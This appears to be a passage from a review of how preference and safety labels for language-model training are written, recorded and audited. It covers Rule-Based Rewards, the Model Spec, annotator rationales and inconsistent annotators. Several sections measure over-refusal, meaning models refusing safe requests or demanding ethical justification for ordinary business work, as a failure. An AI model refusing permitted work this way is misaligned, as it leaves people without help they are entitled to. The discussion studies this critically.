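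The researchers then break good and bad behaviour into propositions, statements that are true or false of a response, such as "it contains a short apology", "it says the model cannot comply" or "it criticises the user's values". Whether a proposition counts for or against a response depends on the response type, so saying "I can't help with that" is right for the malware request but wrong for the classification task. Combinations of propositions place each response in one of five classes, from ideal to disallowed.

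For each proposition, a language model acting as the grader reads a description of the policy and some worked examples, then answers yes or no. The method uses the probability of "yes" rather than the answer itself. The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand and revised the grader's prompts where its answers differed from their labels. The largest grader judged 93.6 per cent of propositions correctly and the smallest 43.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

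These probabilities, together with probabilities for the five classes, are the features φᵢ. The total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and the weights w determine how far each feature raises or lowers it. There are between 18 and 23 features, depending on the response type.

To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. The policies determine the order, so no person had to rank them. For each pair in which one response should beat another, the loss is

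max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

which is zero once the better response is at least one point ahead.

For example, suppose the helpfulness model scores a polite refusal 1.5 and a judgmental one 2.0. The loss is 1 + 2.0 − 1.5 = 1.5. If the grader assigns judgmental language a probability of 0.1 in the polite refusal and 0.9 in the judgmental one, and this feature has a weight of −2, the total scores become 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 and 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2. The polite refusal now leads by 1.1, which exceeds the margin of 1, so the loss is zero.

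Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. The weights correct this particular helpfulness model, so a different model would need different weights for the same policy. They therefore do not measure how much stakeholders care about each proposition.

### Rule-Based Rewards against human labels

The researchers compared three large models. One learned from helpfulness data alone. Another also learned from safety ratings by annotators who knew the policies and had spent months on similar work. The third used Rule-Based Rewards. Team members judged responses to 70 requests that called for a refusal and 283 that were safe to answer, without knowing which model wrote each one.

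| Training | Avoided disallowed content | Did not refuse safe requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the percentages for safety and willingness to answer, so it gives them equal weight. The model with no safety training has a higher F1 than the one trained on human ratings, but a stakeholder who would accept many needless refusals to prevent one dangerous answer would choose the model trained on human ratings.

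The team also ran automated tests on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. Most of these tests reused the propositions from training, so they could repeat the grader's mistakes, but Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, ranked the models in the same order. It classified as safe 85.7 per cent of responses from the helpfulness-only model, 98.8 per cent from the model trained with human ratings and 95.2 per cent from the model trained with Rule-Based Rewards.

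Both methods used detailed criteria, but they differed in how those criteria reached the final model. The human ratings were used to train a reward model, which could learn something else from them, as the needless refusals showed. Rule-Based Rewards apply the grader's judgement to each response during reinforcement learning, so every needless refusal loses points.

A good deal of interpretation comes before the propositions, because somebody must first decide whether a request calls for refusal or compliance. Human and automatic labels agreed on 85 per cent of the prompts that the automatic system marked for compliance, and on 90 per cent of those it marked for hard refusal. Mu and colleagues also take the policies as given, assuming that stakeholders have already deliberated. They acknowledge that the method would be harder to apply to tasks such as essay writing, where few qualities can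 be judged with a yes or no.

### What developers publish

The policy in Mu and colleagues' experiments was a simplified example, not one OpenAI uses. The company describes how it intends its models to behave in a long public document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of 27 October, states that the company is training its models to align to the document's principles, that the public text may omit some details, and that models in use do not yet fully reflect it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the text usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead.

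The Spec settles conflicts mainly by a "chain of command". Every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and the higher level prevails. No user can override the hard rules, such as the rule against helping to build a bomb. Most other policies are defaults. If a user asks the model to insult them, it will normally comply, because the policy against abuse has less authority than the request. Truthfulness is a firmer default than tone, and only an explicit instruction can override it. The Spec would therefore favour response A in the warfarin pair, unless the user had asked for false reassurance.

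Authority levels help less when two policies at the same level conflict, as warmth and directness sometimes do. For such cases, the Spec provides lists of considerations and worked examples. One example compares a plain business plan for a tobacco company with a response that first demands an ethical justification, and marks the second as a violation. OpenAI argues that even a very capable model could not infer all this from "be helpful and safe", because intelligence does not determine which trade-offs to make. It adds that people cannot debate where the limits should be unless someone has written them down.

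The Spec deliberately omits training details because they may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. An auditor can therefore compare a preference label with the Spec but cannot assume that the annotator worked from it. The company has also released test scenarios, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents them as a measure of how well models follow the Spec. Because the tests apply to finished models, a failure could come from the labels or from any other part of training.

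An auditor can learn more about the labels from Anthropic's 2022 constitution, because the published principles are the ones the AI annotator received. Bai and colleagues also released many of the prompts and worked examples. Companies tend to publish less of the guidance they give human annotators. Mu and colleagues report that they reviewed a sample of labels each week and sent annotators new instructions where they found gaps. For instance, they had to explain what they meant by "diverse" responses. An auditor of those labels would need every version of the instructions and the date of each change. OpenAI states that the Spec does not cover every internal policy distinction.

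Bai and colleagues say they wrote their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by collecting comments on the Spec through feedback forms and what it calls "collective alignment", and it reports that many changes have come from public feedback. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* put one version in the public domain, so other developers can adapt it. But staff from across the company approve the final text. In Coyne's terms, public comments are evidence for the designers to consider, not an authority that binds them.

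### When more detail makes labels worse

One experiment suggests that detailed criteria can hurt performance. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model score the same responses under six sets of instructions, turned the scores into preference pairs, and trained a model on each set of pairs. They averaged each model's results on five benchmarks of chat, reasoning, coding and other skills.

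| Instructions to the AI annotator | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Score one response, no guidelines | 43.45 |
| Score two together, no guidelines | 41.47 |
| Two together, with explanation | 41.75 |
| Two together, with general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Two together, with general guidelines and explanation | 41.23 |
| Two together, with fine-grained guidelines and explanation | 40.33 |

The simplest instructions beat the most detailed by 3.12 points, but about two-thirds of that gap appears when the annotator switches from scoring one response at a time to scoring two together. The fairest test of detail is to compare the last two rows, where fine-grained guidelines lowered the score by 0.9 points. In that comparison, scores fell on three of the benchmarks, barely changed on a fourth and rose by 0.9 on LiveBench.

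He et al. suggest that checklists restrict the annotator's judgement. The checklists may also have been poor, since language models wrote them. The study measured whether the labels produced a more capable model, not whether they matched anyone's intent. A company that wants short apologies in its refusals might accept a slightly lower benchmark score to get them.

*AIR* did not test human annotators, and the evidence on them favors more guidance. Detailed guidelines sharply raised agreement in Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment, and Sparrow's annotators agreed more about specific rules than about harm in general. Specific rules also gave DeepMind a more accurate classifier of violations. These experiments do not contradict the *AIR* result, because neither tested a chat model trained on each kind of label or had annotators choose between two responses. But they make it unsafe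 to assume that human annotators would also do better with less guidance. A language model already has a broad idea of a good answer from its earlier training, whereas a contractor may have no way to know a company's policy except by reading it.

How annotators receive the criteria may matter more than how detailed the criteria are. Mu and colleagues found that language models were more accurate when they answered one narrow question at a time than when they rated a response against a whole policy. Human annotators can also tire. When Glaese and colleagues needed judgements on every harm rule, they gave each annotator at most five rules per dialogue and divided the rest among others.

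## Recording the reason alongside the choice

An annotator choosing between two responses usually has a set of guidelines to apply, and her label alone does not show which of them decided the choice. Developers can preserve much of this information by recording more about each choice when she makes it.

### A complete record for one pair

The table below shows what a full record for the warfarin pair might contain. The annotator, the guidelines and all the entries are invented.

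| Field | Illustrative entry | Audit question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Material shown | Prompt and both responses, A first; no other context | What did the annotator see, and in what order? |
| Purpose of the label | Evidence about drug safety | Whose judgement should the label carry? |
| Question asked | "Which response gives better medical advice?" | What was she deciding? |
| Guidelines | Version 3.2, 4 May 2026 | Which criteria were in force? |
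| Options offered | A, B, tie, cannot decide, neither acceptable | Could she decline to choose? |
| Choice | A | Which response should score higher? |
| Strength | Much better (3 out of 3) | How big a difference did she see? |
| Deciding principle | 2.1, accuracy about drug interactions, favours A | Which criterion produced the label? |
| Opposing principle | 4.3, warmth, favours B | What did she give up, and for what? |
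| Rationale | "A warns about bleeding. B calls a few tablets harmless, which is false for someone on warfarin." | Does her reason fit the choice, the guidelines and the text? |
| Annotator | P-014 (pseudonym), pharmacist | Could she judge this, and do her labels show a pattern? |
| Process | 9 June 2026; 3 min 40 s; no AI help; no revisions | Did she judge carefully and independently? |

The guideline version matters because a label that looks wrong under version 3.2 may have been right under version 3.1.

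The record should also distinguish ties from pairs the annotator can't decide. A tie means she thinks the responses are equally good, which is a reason to train their scores towards each other. If she can't decide because she doesn't know the pharmacology, the pair should go to a pharmacist. If she can't decide because accuracy favours one response and warmth the other, the guideline writers need to settle the conflict. Merging or dropping these cases hides where the criteria are incomplete.

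### Justifications written after the choice

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, released a dataset with several of these fields. The researchers, mostly at NVIDIA, believed it was the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with justifications written by people. For each pair of responses, annotators first rated both on five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. They then chose the better response, said whether it was slightly, clearly or much better, and explained why in a text box.

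The guidelines told annotators to prioritize following instructions, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity when these conflicted. Annotators could call a response "slightly better" only if the two did not differ in correctness or in following instructions, and had to choose "much better" if only one was correct. In the warfarin pair, a pharmacist following these guidelines would therefore have to mark A as much better. The strength of a label suggests the reason for it but doesn't establish it, because annotators also used "much better" for major differences in readability.

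Wang and colleagues gave annotators no way to record a tie, because they wanted to stop them avoiding a choice. Annotators could only choose a response or mark "neither response is valid", which was for pairs in which both were very bad. Between three and five people labelled most pairs. The researchers kept the three most similar scores for each pair, discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart, and rounded their mean to the nearest whole number. They also left out the 22 per cent of pairs whose rounded mean was zero, which happened when annotators disagreed about which response was better. This left 7,118 pairs.

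Agreement rose from a weighted κ of 0.489 for the raw scores to 0.878 for the final data. Most of the increase came from removing disagreement, so the final figure is weak evidence that annotators understood the guidelines in the same way, although Wang and colleagues take it as a sign of reliable data. The procedure can also remove the score of the annotator best qualified to judge. Suppose three annotators with no medical training give the warfarin pair scores of 3, 3 and 2 in favour of response B, and a pharmacist gives 3 in favour of A. The procedure drops the pharmacist's score, averages the other three to 2.67, and labels B as much better.

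The justifications averaged about 100 words. Annotators had little guidance on how to write them, and only about half of the sentences stating a preference included the word "because". In 7.6 per cent of cases, the justification stated no preference. Some of these annotators wrote that the responses were equally good, although the form had made them pick one. Wang and colleagues excluded justifications without a stated preference to keep the format uniform, and so lost some of the best evidence that the forced choices were not real preferences.

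A language model then classified the justifications by what they discussed. It found that 77.5 per cent discussed helpfulness, 61.4 per cent correctness and 23.6 per cent verbosity. Stylistic qualities such as friendliness came up in 5.9 per cent, and agreement with the user's views or imitation of the user's style in 1.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that their guidance had kept annotators focused on substance. But annotators had just rated both responses for helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, so those words were fresh in their minds, and people can be swayed by a friendly tone without mentioning it. Annotators also preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of pairs and the first in 36.5 per cent. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, but annotators may also have favoured whichever they read last, which nobody would write down as a reason.

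Wang and colleagues tested whether the extra fields produced better reward models. Strength did seem to help. They multiplied the usual Bradley–Terry loss by the strength m:

loss = −m · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the model already scores A two points above B, the loss is 0.13 for a slight preference and 0.38 for a strong one, as if the strong preference appeared three times in the data. Weighting the loss this way raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7. The gain is small, and some of it may be luck because the researchers also used RewardBench to pick which saved copy of each model to report.

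Training on the justifications did not improve benchmark accuracy. A model that learned to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1, while the same design trained on the verdict alone scored 90.0 and the best Bradley–Terry model scored 94.1. Wang and colleagues warn that more structured explanations or a larger dataset could give a different result, and other methods of learning from rationales have since appeared. These scores measure only benchmark accuracy, and a justification can still help an auditor find a bad label.

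### Naming the criterion before the label

Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, reverse the usual order. In their method, guideline-centred annotation, annotators never choose a label. They read a text and select the guidelines that apply to it, and a fixed table, which they don't see, converts each guideline into a label. A guideline such as "the author uses sarcasm" might correspond to the label "subjective". The annotator supplies the first step below and the researchers the second:

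text → applicable guidelines → label

The researchers compared this with ordinary labelling. Four annotators worked in two pairs, and each pair classified the same 200 sentences from English-language news as subjective or objective. One pair assigned labels directly, and the other chose from 12 guidelines. Agreement on the final labels, measured by Krippendorff's α, was 0.54 and 0.62 in the two batches for the pair that labelled directly, and 0.46 and 0.58 for the pair that used guidelines. Agreement on the guidelines was only 0.29 and 0.39.

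The guideline-centred pair chose different guidelines for 115 sentences, but the resulting labels matched for 66 of them. An ordinary dataset records only the labels, so all 66 would have counted as agreement even though the annotators had applied the criteria differently. The two people who labelled directly said that they consulted the guidelines mainly for hard sentences and increasingly relied on their own criteria. Ruggeri and colleagues point out that these two may have absorbed the guidelines by then, but there is no way to tell from their labels.

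The same problem appears in trained models. Ruggeri and colleagues trained a classifier on social media comments labeled for whether they were sexist and, if so, what kind of sexism they showed. It correctly flagged 788 sexist comments in the test set, but identified the wrong kind of sexism in 423 of them. Anyone who checked only whether the comments were correctly flagged as sexist would have counted those 423 as successes.

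This study did not test the method on preference pairs, and applying it to them would require two changes. Annotators would have to say which response each principle favours, and the developer would need a rule for combining the answers. Ruggeri and colleagues used a majority vote when several guidelines applied. For the warfarin pair, that could select the warmer, more detailed response over the more accurate one by two votes to one. A ranking like the one in HelpSteer2-Preference would avoid this. If the developer later decided that warmth mattered more, it could also change the ranking and derive new labels without new annotation.

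Ruggeri and colleagues rejected the simpler option of asking for both a guideline and a label, because annotators might choose the label first and then find a guideline to fit it. Hiding the label would be harder when annotators compare two answers, because they will probably form a favourite whether or not the form asks for one, and can then select the principles that support it.

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the criterion part of the question. Its test of reward models has 3,725 comparisons of text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each item contains a prompt, two responses, a criterion in words and the preferred response under that criterion, with ties allowed. Under the criterion "is medically accurate", the label for the warfarin pair would be A, and under "sounds reassuring" it could be B. Both labels would be correct, but in a dataset that doesn't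 record criteria they would look like a disagreement.

Writing usable criteria was difficult even for the three computer science doctoral students who did the annotation. The researchers discarded 23 per cent of items because the criterion was invalid, and then another 15 per cent because the annotators' preferences conflicted. A criterion shows what the annotator had to judge, but not what she noticed in the responses or whether she would normally care about that quality.

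Jin and colleagues' training data is less informative about intent. It includes about 69,000 pairs with criteria, but GPT-4o wrote those criteria. The researchers gave it pairs from existing datasets and asked it for a criterion that would favor one of the responses, then had three other models check that the criterion matched the label. This data can teach a reward model to follow different criteria, but it isn't evidence of why the original annotators chose as they did. An auditor who found such a criterion in a data record could easily mistake it for the annotator's reason. The record should state who wrote each criterion and when.

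### Checking explanations as annotators write them

The most elaborate of these designs is the privacy dataset in *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), which studied AI agents that send emails and messages for their users and sometimes reveal more than they should. The dataset contains 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of messages. In one example, an aid worker asks an agent to send a logistics officer a list of households that need extra rations, with family sizes and registration numbers. Response A contains what she asked for, and Response B adds medical notes, including one about a breastfeeding mother's swollen legs.

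The annotator marked B as leaking sensitive information, described the leak and preferred A. She explained that A "only shares operational data" and completes the task, while B exposes medical details. An auditor can check each part of her explanation against the two messages.

To produce such records, the interface had annotators mark whether each response leaked sensitive information or omitted something relevant, and describe each problem in at least six words. They then gave a preference on a five-point scale that included a tie, and explained it in at least 12 words. The interface warned them if they spent less than 90 seconds on the pair or appeared to contradict themselves, for example by preferring the only response they had marked as a leak, or by choosing a tie after marking the responses differently. They could override these warnings.

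Tamber and colleagues showed each annotator an AI-written list of the information in each message only after she had submitted her answers, so that the list would not influence her first judgement. She could then revise her answers. A language model later audited every explanation. It scored the explanation's specificity, identified which response the explanation favoured, looked for conflicts with the annotator's marks, and checked that the details she mentioned were in the text. The researchers reviewed annotators whose explanations were often flagged, and removed all the work of those they confirmed to be unreliable.

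These checks can find careless records, but they can also influence annotators' judgements. An annotator might reasonably think that a message with a trivial leak is better than a useless one. Warning her that this looks like a mistake implies that leaks matter more than omissions. If she then changes her answer, the record will be consistent but may no longer reflect her view. A developer that uses such warnings should store the first answer, the warning and the final answer.

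Annotators agreed on 78.1 per cent of preferences (κ = 0.606). They agreed almost as often on omissions (75.8 per cent), but κ was only 0.120, largely because omissions were uncommon. Annotators also hadn't seen the emails, files and other material available to the agent, so they could usually spot an omission only when the other response included the missing detail. A record therefore needs to list what the annotators saw, because "no omission" here meant that they had noticed none by comparing two messages.

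The annotations did make LLM judges more consistent. Tamber and colleagues had four judges assess new responses to the same prompts, with and without the human annotations of the original pair. With the annotations, average agreement between judges rose from a κ of 0.47 to 0.71 on leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 on omissions. Any shared guidance, right or wrong, would produce some of this increase, so a better test is whether the judges also agreed more with gold labels, which the researchers wrote for 60 responses. On leaks, the judges' average κ with the gold labels was 0.45 without annotations, 0.54 with annotations of the other response in the pair, and 0.59 with annotations of both. GPT-5.5, the judge that did best without annotations, scored 0.59 both with none and with all of them.

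The judges always received the labels and explanations together, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed. The training results can't show this either. Small models trained with a reward from a judge that read the annotations did better than those trained with a separate reward model, which had learned only from preferences and leak labels. But the judge also had marks for omissions and could consult annotations of the prompt it was scoring.

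Tamber and colleagues dropped annotations marked "unsure" after reviewing them. HelpSteer2-Preference excluded pairs on which annotators were divided, and *Omni-Reward* excluded conflicting preferences. Keeping such cases out of training data is reasonable because they may add noise, but a developer could save them in a separate file for auditors.

### Documenting the whole dataset

Much of the model record is the same for thousands of pairs, so a developer can state it once in the dataset's documentation. The best-known format is the datasheet, a list of questions about why and how the data was made. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) argues that the answers are often vague and that there is no standard way to assess them. It compares four existing documentation schemes and finds that only one, BetterBench, covers the guidelines given to annotators. A dataset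 can therefore have a complete datasheet that omits the criteria behind its labels.

DataRubrics scores a dataset on ten dimensions, including its sources, annotators and quality checks. People or language models can apply it. It is intended for conferences, whose current rules for dataset papers vary. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, introduced compulsory structured metadata and a checklist for these papers in 2025, while two of its main rivals, ICML and ICLR, required neither. A rubric could show that a paper doesn't describe its annotation guidelines, but a reviewer would need records of individual choices to check whether annotators followed them.

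The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires some documentation of the data used to train high-risk AI systems. Under Article 10, providers must have suitable practices for "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation" and must formulate their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". For preference data, the second requirement is close to a duty to say what a label means. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must include "labelling procedures" and how the provider obtained and selected the data.

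These duties apply only to high-risk systems and have not yet taken effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Article 10 doesn't bind the maker of a general chat assistant unless the assistant's intended use makes it high-risk, although providers of general-purpose models have separate documentation duties. Even a provider bound by Article 10 could probably comply by describing its procedure and assumptions, without recording a reason for any particular label.

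### Time, privacy and borrowed reasons

Reasons take time to record. In the experiment by Ruggeri and colleagues, a batch of 100 sentences took about 60 minutes with direct labelling and about 150 minutes with guidelines. Longer material takes far more time. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), people judged 1,019 recordings of AI agents operating computers and tagged each failure with its causes. With three annotators per recording and a review of disputed cases, the work took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per recording.

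If writing a rationale adds two minutes to each comparison, 100,000 comparisons take about 3,300 extra hours. A developer could instead ask for reasons on a random sample. But annotators who know in advance which pairs are in the sample may judge those pairs more carefully than the rest, and annotators who find out only after choosing have to reconstruct their reasons.

Explanations can also reveal personal details about their writers, such as their health, religion or politics, particularly when a pseudonym links many explanations by one person. The PrivacyAlign annotators consented to the use of their explanations and gave no identifying details. Each could label only six pairs, which limits what anyone could infer about them, but also how much an auditor can learn about their labeling habits. Detecting an annotator who always rewards brevity requires a longer history, and projects that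 keep such histories should restrict who can read them.

An annotator may also paste in an old explanation or ask a chatbot for a new one. Minimum lengths rule out answers such as "A is better" but don't prevent this. The audit in PrivacyAlign might not catch it either, since a competent chatbot can write an explanation that is specific, consistent and faithful to the text. Duplicate explanations are easy to find. To detect chatbot-written ones, a developer may have to rely on typing records or ask annotators to discuss a few of their choices, and both methods add to the cost and intrude further on annotators.

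### Reasons invented after the choice

An honest annotator can still be wrong about her own reasons. Psychologists have found that people sometimes defend a choice they never made, so a fluent rationale does not prove what caused a label. In the illustrative record, the pharmacist may have preferred response A because it was short and noticed the false claim about ibuprofen only when she had to explain her choice.

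An auditor who wants to know whether the label is right under the guidelines can use the rationale even if the annotator invented it after choosing. It points to a claim in response B and a principle in the guidelines, both of which anyone can check. If the guidelines do favour A for that reason, the label is sound. A rationale that contradicts the text or cites an irrelevant principle is a good sign that the label needs another look.

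The objection is much stronger if the auditor wants to predict other labels. An annotator who chooses answers for their brevity but cites accuracy will produce good labels as long as the accurate answers are short, and an auditor couldn't tell from her rationales what will happen when they aren't. Asking her to state her principle before she chooses may help, although she could have made up her mind already. A better test is for a developer to give her, or similar annotators, a pair in which the short answer is the dangerous one and see which they choose.

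## Why annotators depart from the written criteria

Suppose five annotators judge the warfarin pair under guidelines that put accuracy first but also tell them to penalise answers that alarm users needlessly. All five choose response B, which is comforting but wrong about the danger. The first thought she had to predict which answer the user would enjoy. The second thought the warning about bleeding was needlessly alarming. The third understood the guidelines but thought kindness mattered more than accuracy. The fourth clicked without reading, and the fifth had no view but chose because the form required an answer.

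The data record contains five identical labels. Retraining all five might help the annotator who misread the task, but it would not fix the wording that misled her colleague. A developer needs a different test for each cause, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misread task | Ask the annotator what she was judging; restate the task and repeat some pairs | Clearer instructions, practice, new labels |
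| Ambiguous guideline | Ask which clause she applied; look for two reasonable readings of it | Amend the clause and relabel the pairs it affects |
| Differing values | Clarify the clause, then ask separately for her own view; see whether it holds when she judges again | Decide whose view the label should carry |
| Carelessness | Include pairs with an obvious answer; check the time taken | More time, better pay, or removal |
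| No settled preference | Repeat and reword pairs for annotators who pass the obvious ones; offer a "no preference" option | Record the option; give the label little or no weight |

Asking the annotator separately for her own view matters because clarifying the criteria can change her labels without changing that view. Once she knows that the company wants the warning rewarded, she may choose response A and still think B is kinder.

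In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) sort disagreement into operational failures, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. They warn that ambiguity and pluralism overlap. The principle that outputs should encourage "a sense of brotherhood" is vague, but making it precise means choosing one group's understanding of brotherhood over another's.

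### Inferring an annotator's rules from her labels

Oesterling and colleagues fit a small, readable model to each annotator's existing labels instead of asking annotators for their reasons. This annotator policy model uses a list of things a text contains to predict whether the annotator will call it safe or unsafe.

To build the list, they had GPT-4o pick out safety-related words and phrases from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and responses with safety labels. They then merged similar items, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition", which left 483 concepts. Another model marked which concepts were present in each text, about ten on average. The concepts describe content, such as "weaponry", but do not classify it as harmful or harmless. Any difference between two annotators' models should therefore come from the annotators' judgements.

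One version of the model is a set of rules. Part of the set fitted to GPT-4o's own safety labels, for example, amounts to:

unsafe if (weaponry) or (substances and drug consumption methods)

The other version gives each concept a weight and adds up the weights of those present:

P(unsafe) = σ(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ), with every w ≥ 0

Here cᵢ is 1 if concept i is present and 0 if not, and b is a negative starting value that makes "safe" the default. No concept can make a text safer. This restriction keeps the models simple, but they fit poorly if an annotator accepts drug dose information only with a warning. The researchers would have to add a separate concept for a missing warning.

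The researchers first tested the method on five language models acting as annotators. On BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons, the weighted version predicted between 73 and 82 per cent of each model's labels, and 90 per cent of the human labels supplied with the dataset. The paper's summary reports accuracy above 80 per cent, but only three of the five models reached that level on BeaverTails, and none did on a second dataset, WildGuardMix. The rules therefore predict most of a language model's labels but get roughly one in four or five wrong.

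The researchers ran two further tests of whether the rules described real causes. In the first, they told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted models recovered the difference. In the second, they had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts a fitted model relied on. The annotator's new label matched the fitted model's prediction for most of the edited texts. Some edits were poor tests because GPT-4o had only added a note saying the content was fictional.

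### Misreadings and gaps in a safety policy

The researchers then studied human annotators using DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. Users in these conversations tried to provoke bad behaviour, and annotators had to judge only whether the chatbot's response was safe. Safety experts supplied a gold label for each conversation. Because the task depends on who did what, the researchers added concepts that name the actor, such as "model: asks a follow-up question".

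They fitted one set of rules to each annotator's labels and another to the gold labels, then looked for rules that appeared only in the annotator's set. Three patterns stood out:

- Some annotators called a conversation unsafe when the user behaved harmfully, even if the chatbot responded safely. Oesterling and colleagues class this as an operational failure, because the task was to judge the response alone.
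- Some objected when the chatbot deflected, changing the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The gold labels treated deflection as safe, but the policy did not settle whether it was good enough.
- Some objected when the chatbot asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic, which could encourage the user to continue. The gold labels called these safe too, and again the policy was unclear.

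A clearer task description fixes the misreading. The other two patterns require someone to decide what the policy should be, and the annotators may have the better argument.

Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted rules show what annotators disagree about but not why. To distinguish misreading from ambiguity, they compared each rule with the instructions. An annotator who flagged conversations with abusive users may have judged the user instead of the reply, or she may have thought that a polite reply condones abuse, which is close to the objection to deflection. A developer could test this by replacing the polite reply with a flat refusal. If the annotator still marks the conversation unsafe, she is probably judging the user.

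The reported accuracy figures also come from language models and from each dataset's pooled labels, not from the individual people in DICES. With only 350 conversations per person, a rule could be based on just a few cases.

Oesterling and colleagues looked for differences in values by fitting rules to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature before changing the subject. Millennials were more likely than older annotators to call this unsafe. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated annotators judged this unsafe, while those with a high school education or less judged it safe. The researchers do not claim that age or education caused these differences.

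One proposal is to add the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, so that the policy covers anything that any group considers harmful. But adding rules can only increase the number of responses classified as unsafe. A group that finds the majority's rules too strict would gain nothing, even if its view were considered equally.

### When there may be no preference to record

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people answer survey questions about issues on which they have no real opinion. When researchers asked the same people again months later, many of the answers were close to random. These answers are called non-attitudes. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that preference data also contains non-attitudes, especially where the question is unfamiliar or depends on values.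 They accept that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

They place annotators' responses on a spectrum. A non-attitude carries no information about what the annotator values. An annotator forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it carries some information but may change with the wording. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across equivalent questions. They treat mistakes such as misusing the rating scale as a separate category, measurement artefacts.

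Under the Bradley–Terry model, if an annotator would choose response A over response B 75 per cent of the time, the gap between their scores should be about 1.1, and her weak preference is worth learning from. If she has no preference and picks at random, the gap should be zero. A single label cannot distinguish these cases, because she may record "A" in either case.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest telling them apart by repeating questions later, rewording the questions, reversing the order of the responses and asking about related cases. None of these tests will catch an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the designers meant "supportive". Her answers are stable and sincere, but they measure how informative a response is, not how supportive. Finding her requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how different groups use the criterion.

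The researchers applied some of these tests to PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Both used scales of about 100 points. One PRISM annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

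The researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical response from the same model differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to measurement artefacts and one to a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers examined only inconsistent scores. They also relied on their own judgement of whether anyone could have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes on that basis, but a careless click could have produced the same scores.

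Their broader figure for PRISM is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it looks. They report inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 similar pairs, or 20 per cent. Nearly all of the 136 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the annotator may have had good reason to give a different score.

PluriHarms used three pairs of prompts that a single researcher had judged equivalent. In 16.7 per cent of cases, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version. However, the average ratings of those two prompts also differed, by 15 points. One asked how to "rapidly increase reactivity", which some people may have read as sabotage, and the other how to "maximize reactor power output", which they may have read as reckless engineering.

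### Whether filtering removes noise or people

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering inconsistent annotators out of PluriHarms flipped the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above the middle of the scale. They then compared panels drawn from all annotators with panels drawn only from the more consistent half or only from the less consistent half.

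According to the paper's appendix, using only the consistent half changed the majority label for 17 prompts, and using only the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The headline figure of 18.6 per cent implies a total of about 91 prompts if it counts only the 17 flips, or about 150 if it counts all 28. It may therefore combine both comparisons, in which case filtering alone had a smaller effect.

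A larger problem is how the researchers measured inconsistency. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm, and compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random groups of prompts. They counted ratings as consistent when the ratio of within-theme to random-group variation was well below 1. They did not ask people to rate the same prompt twice.

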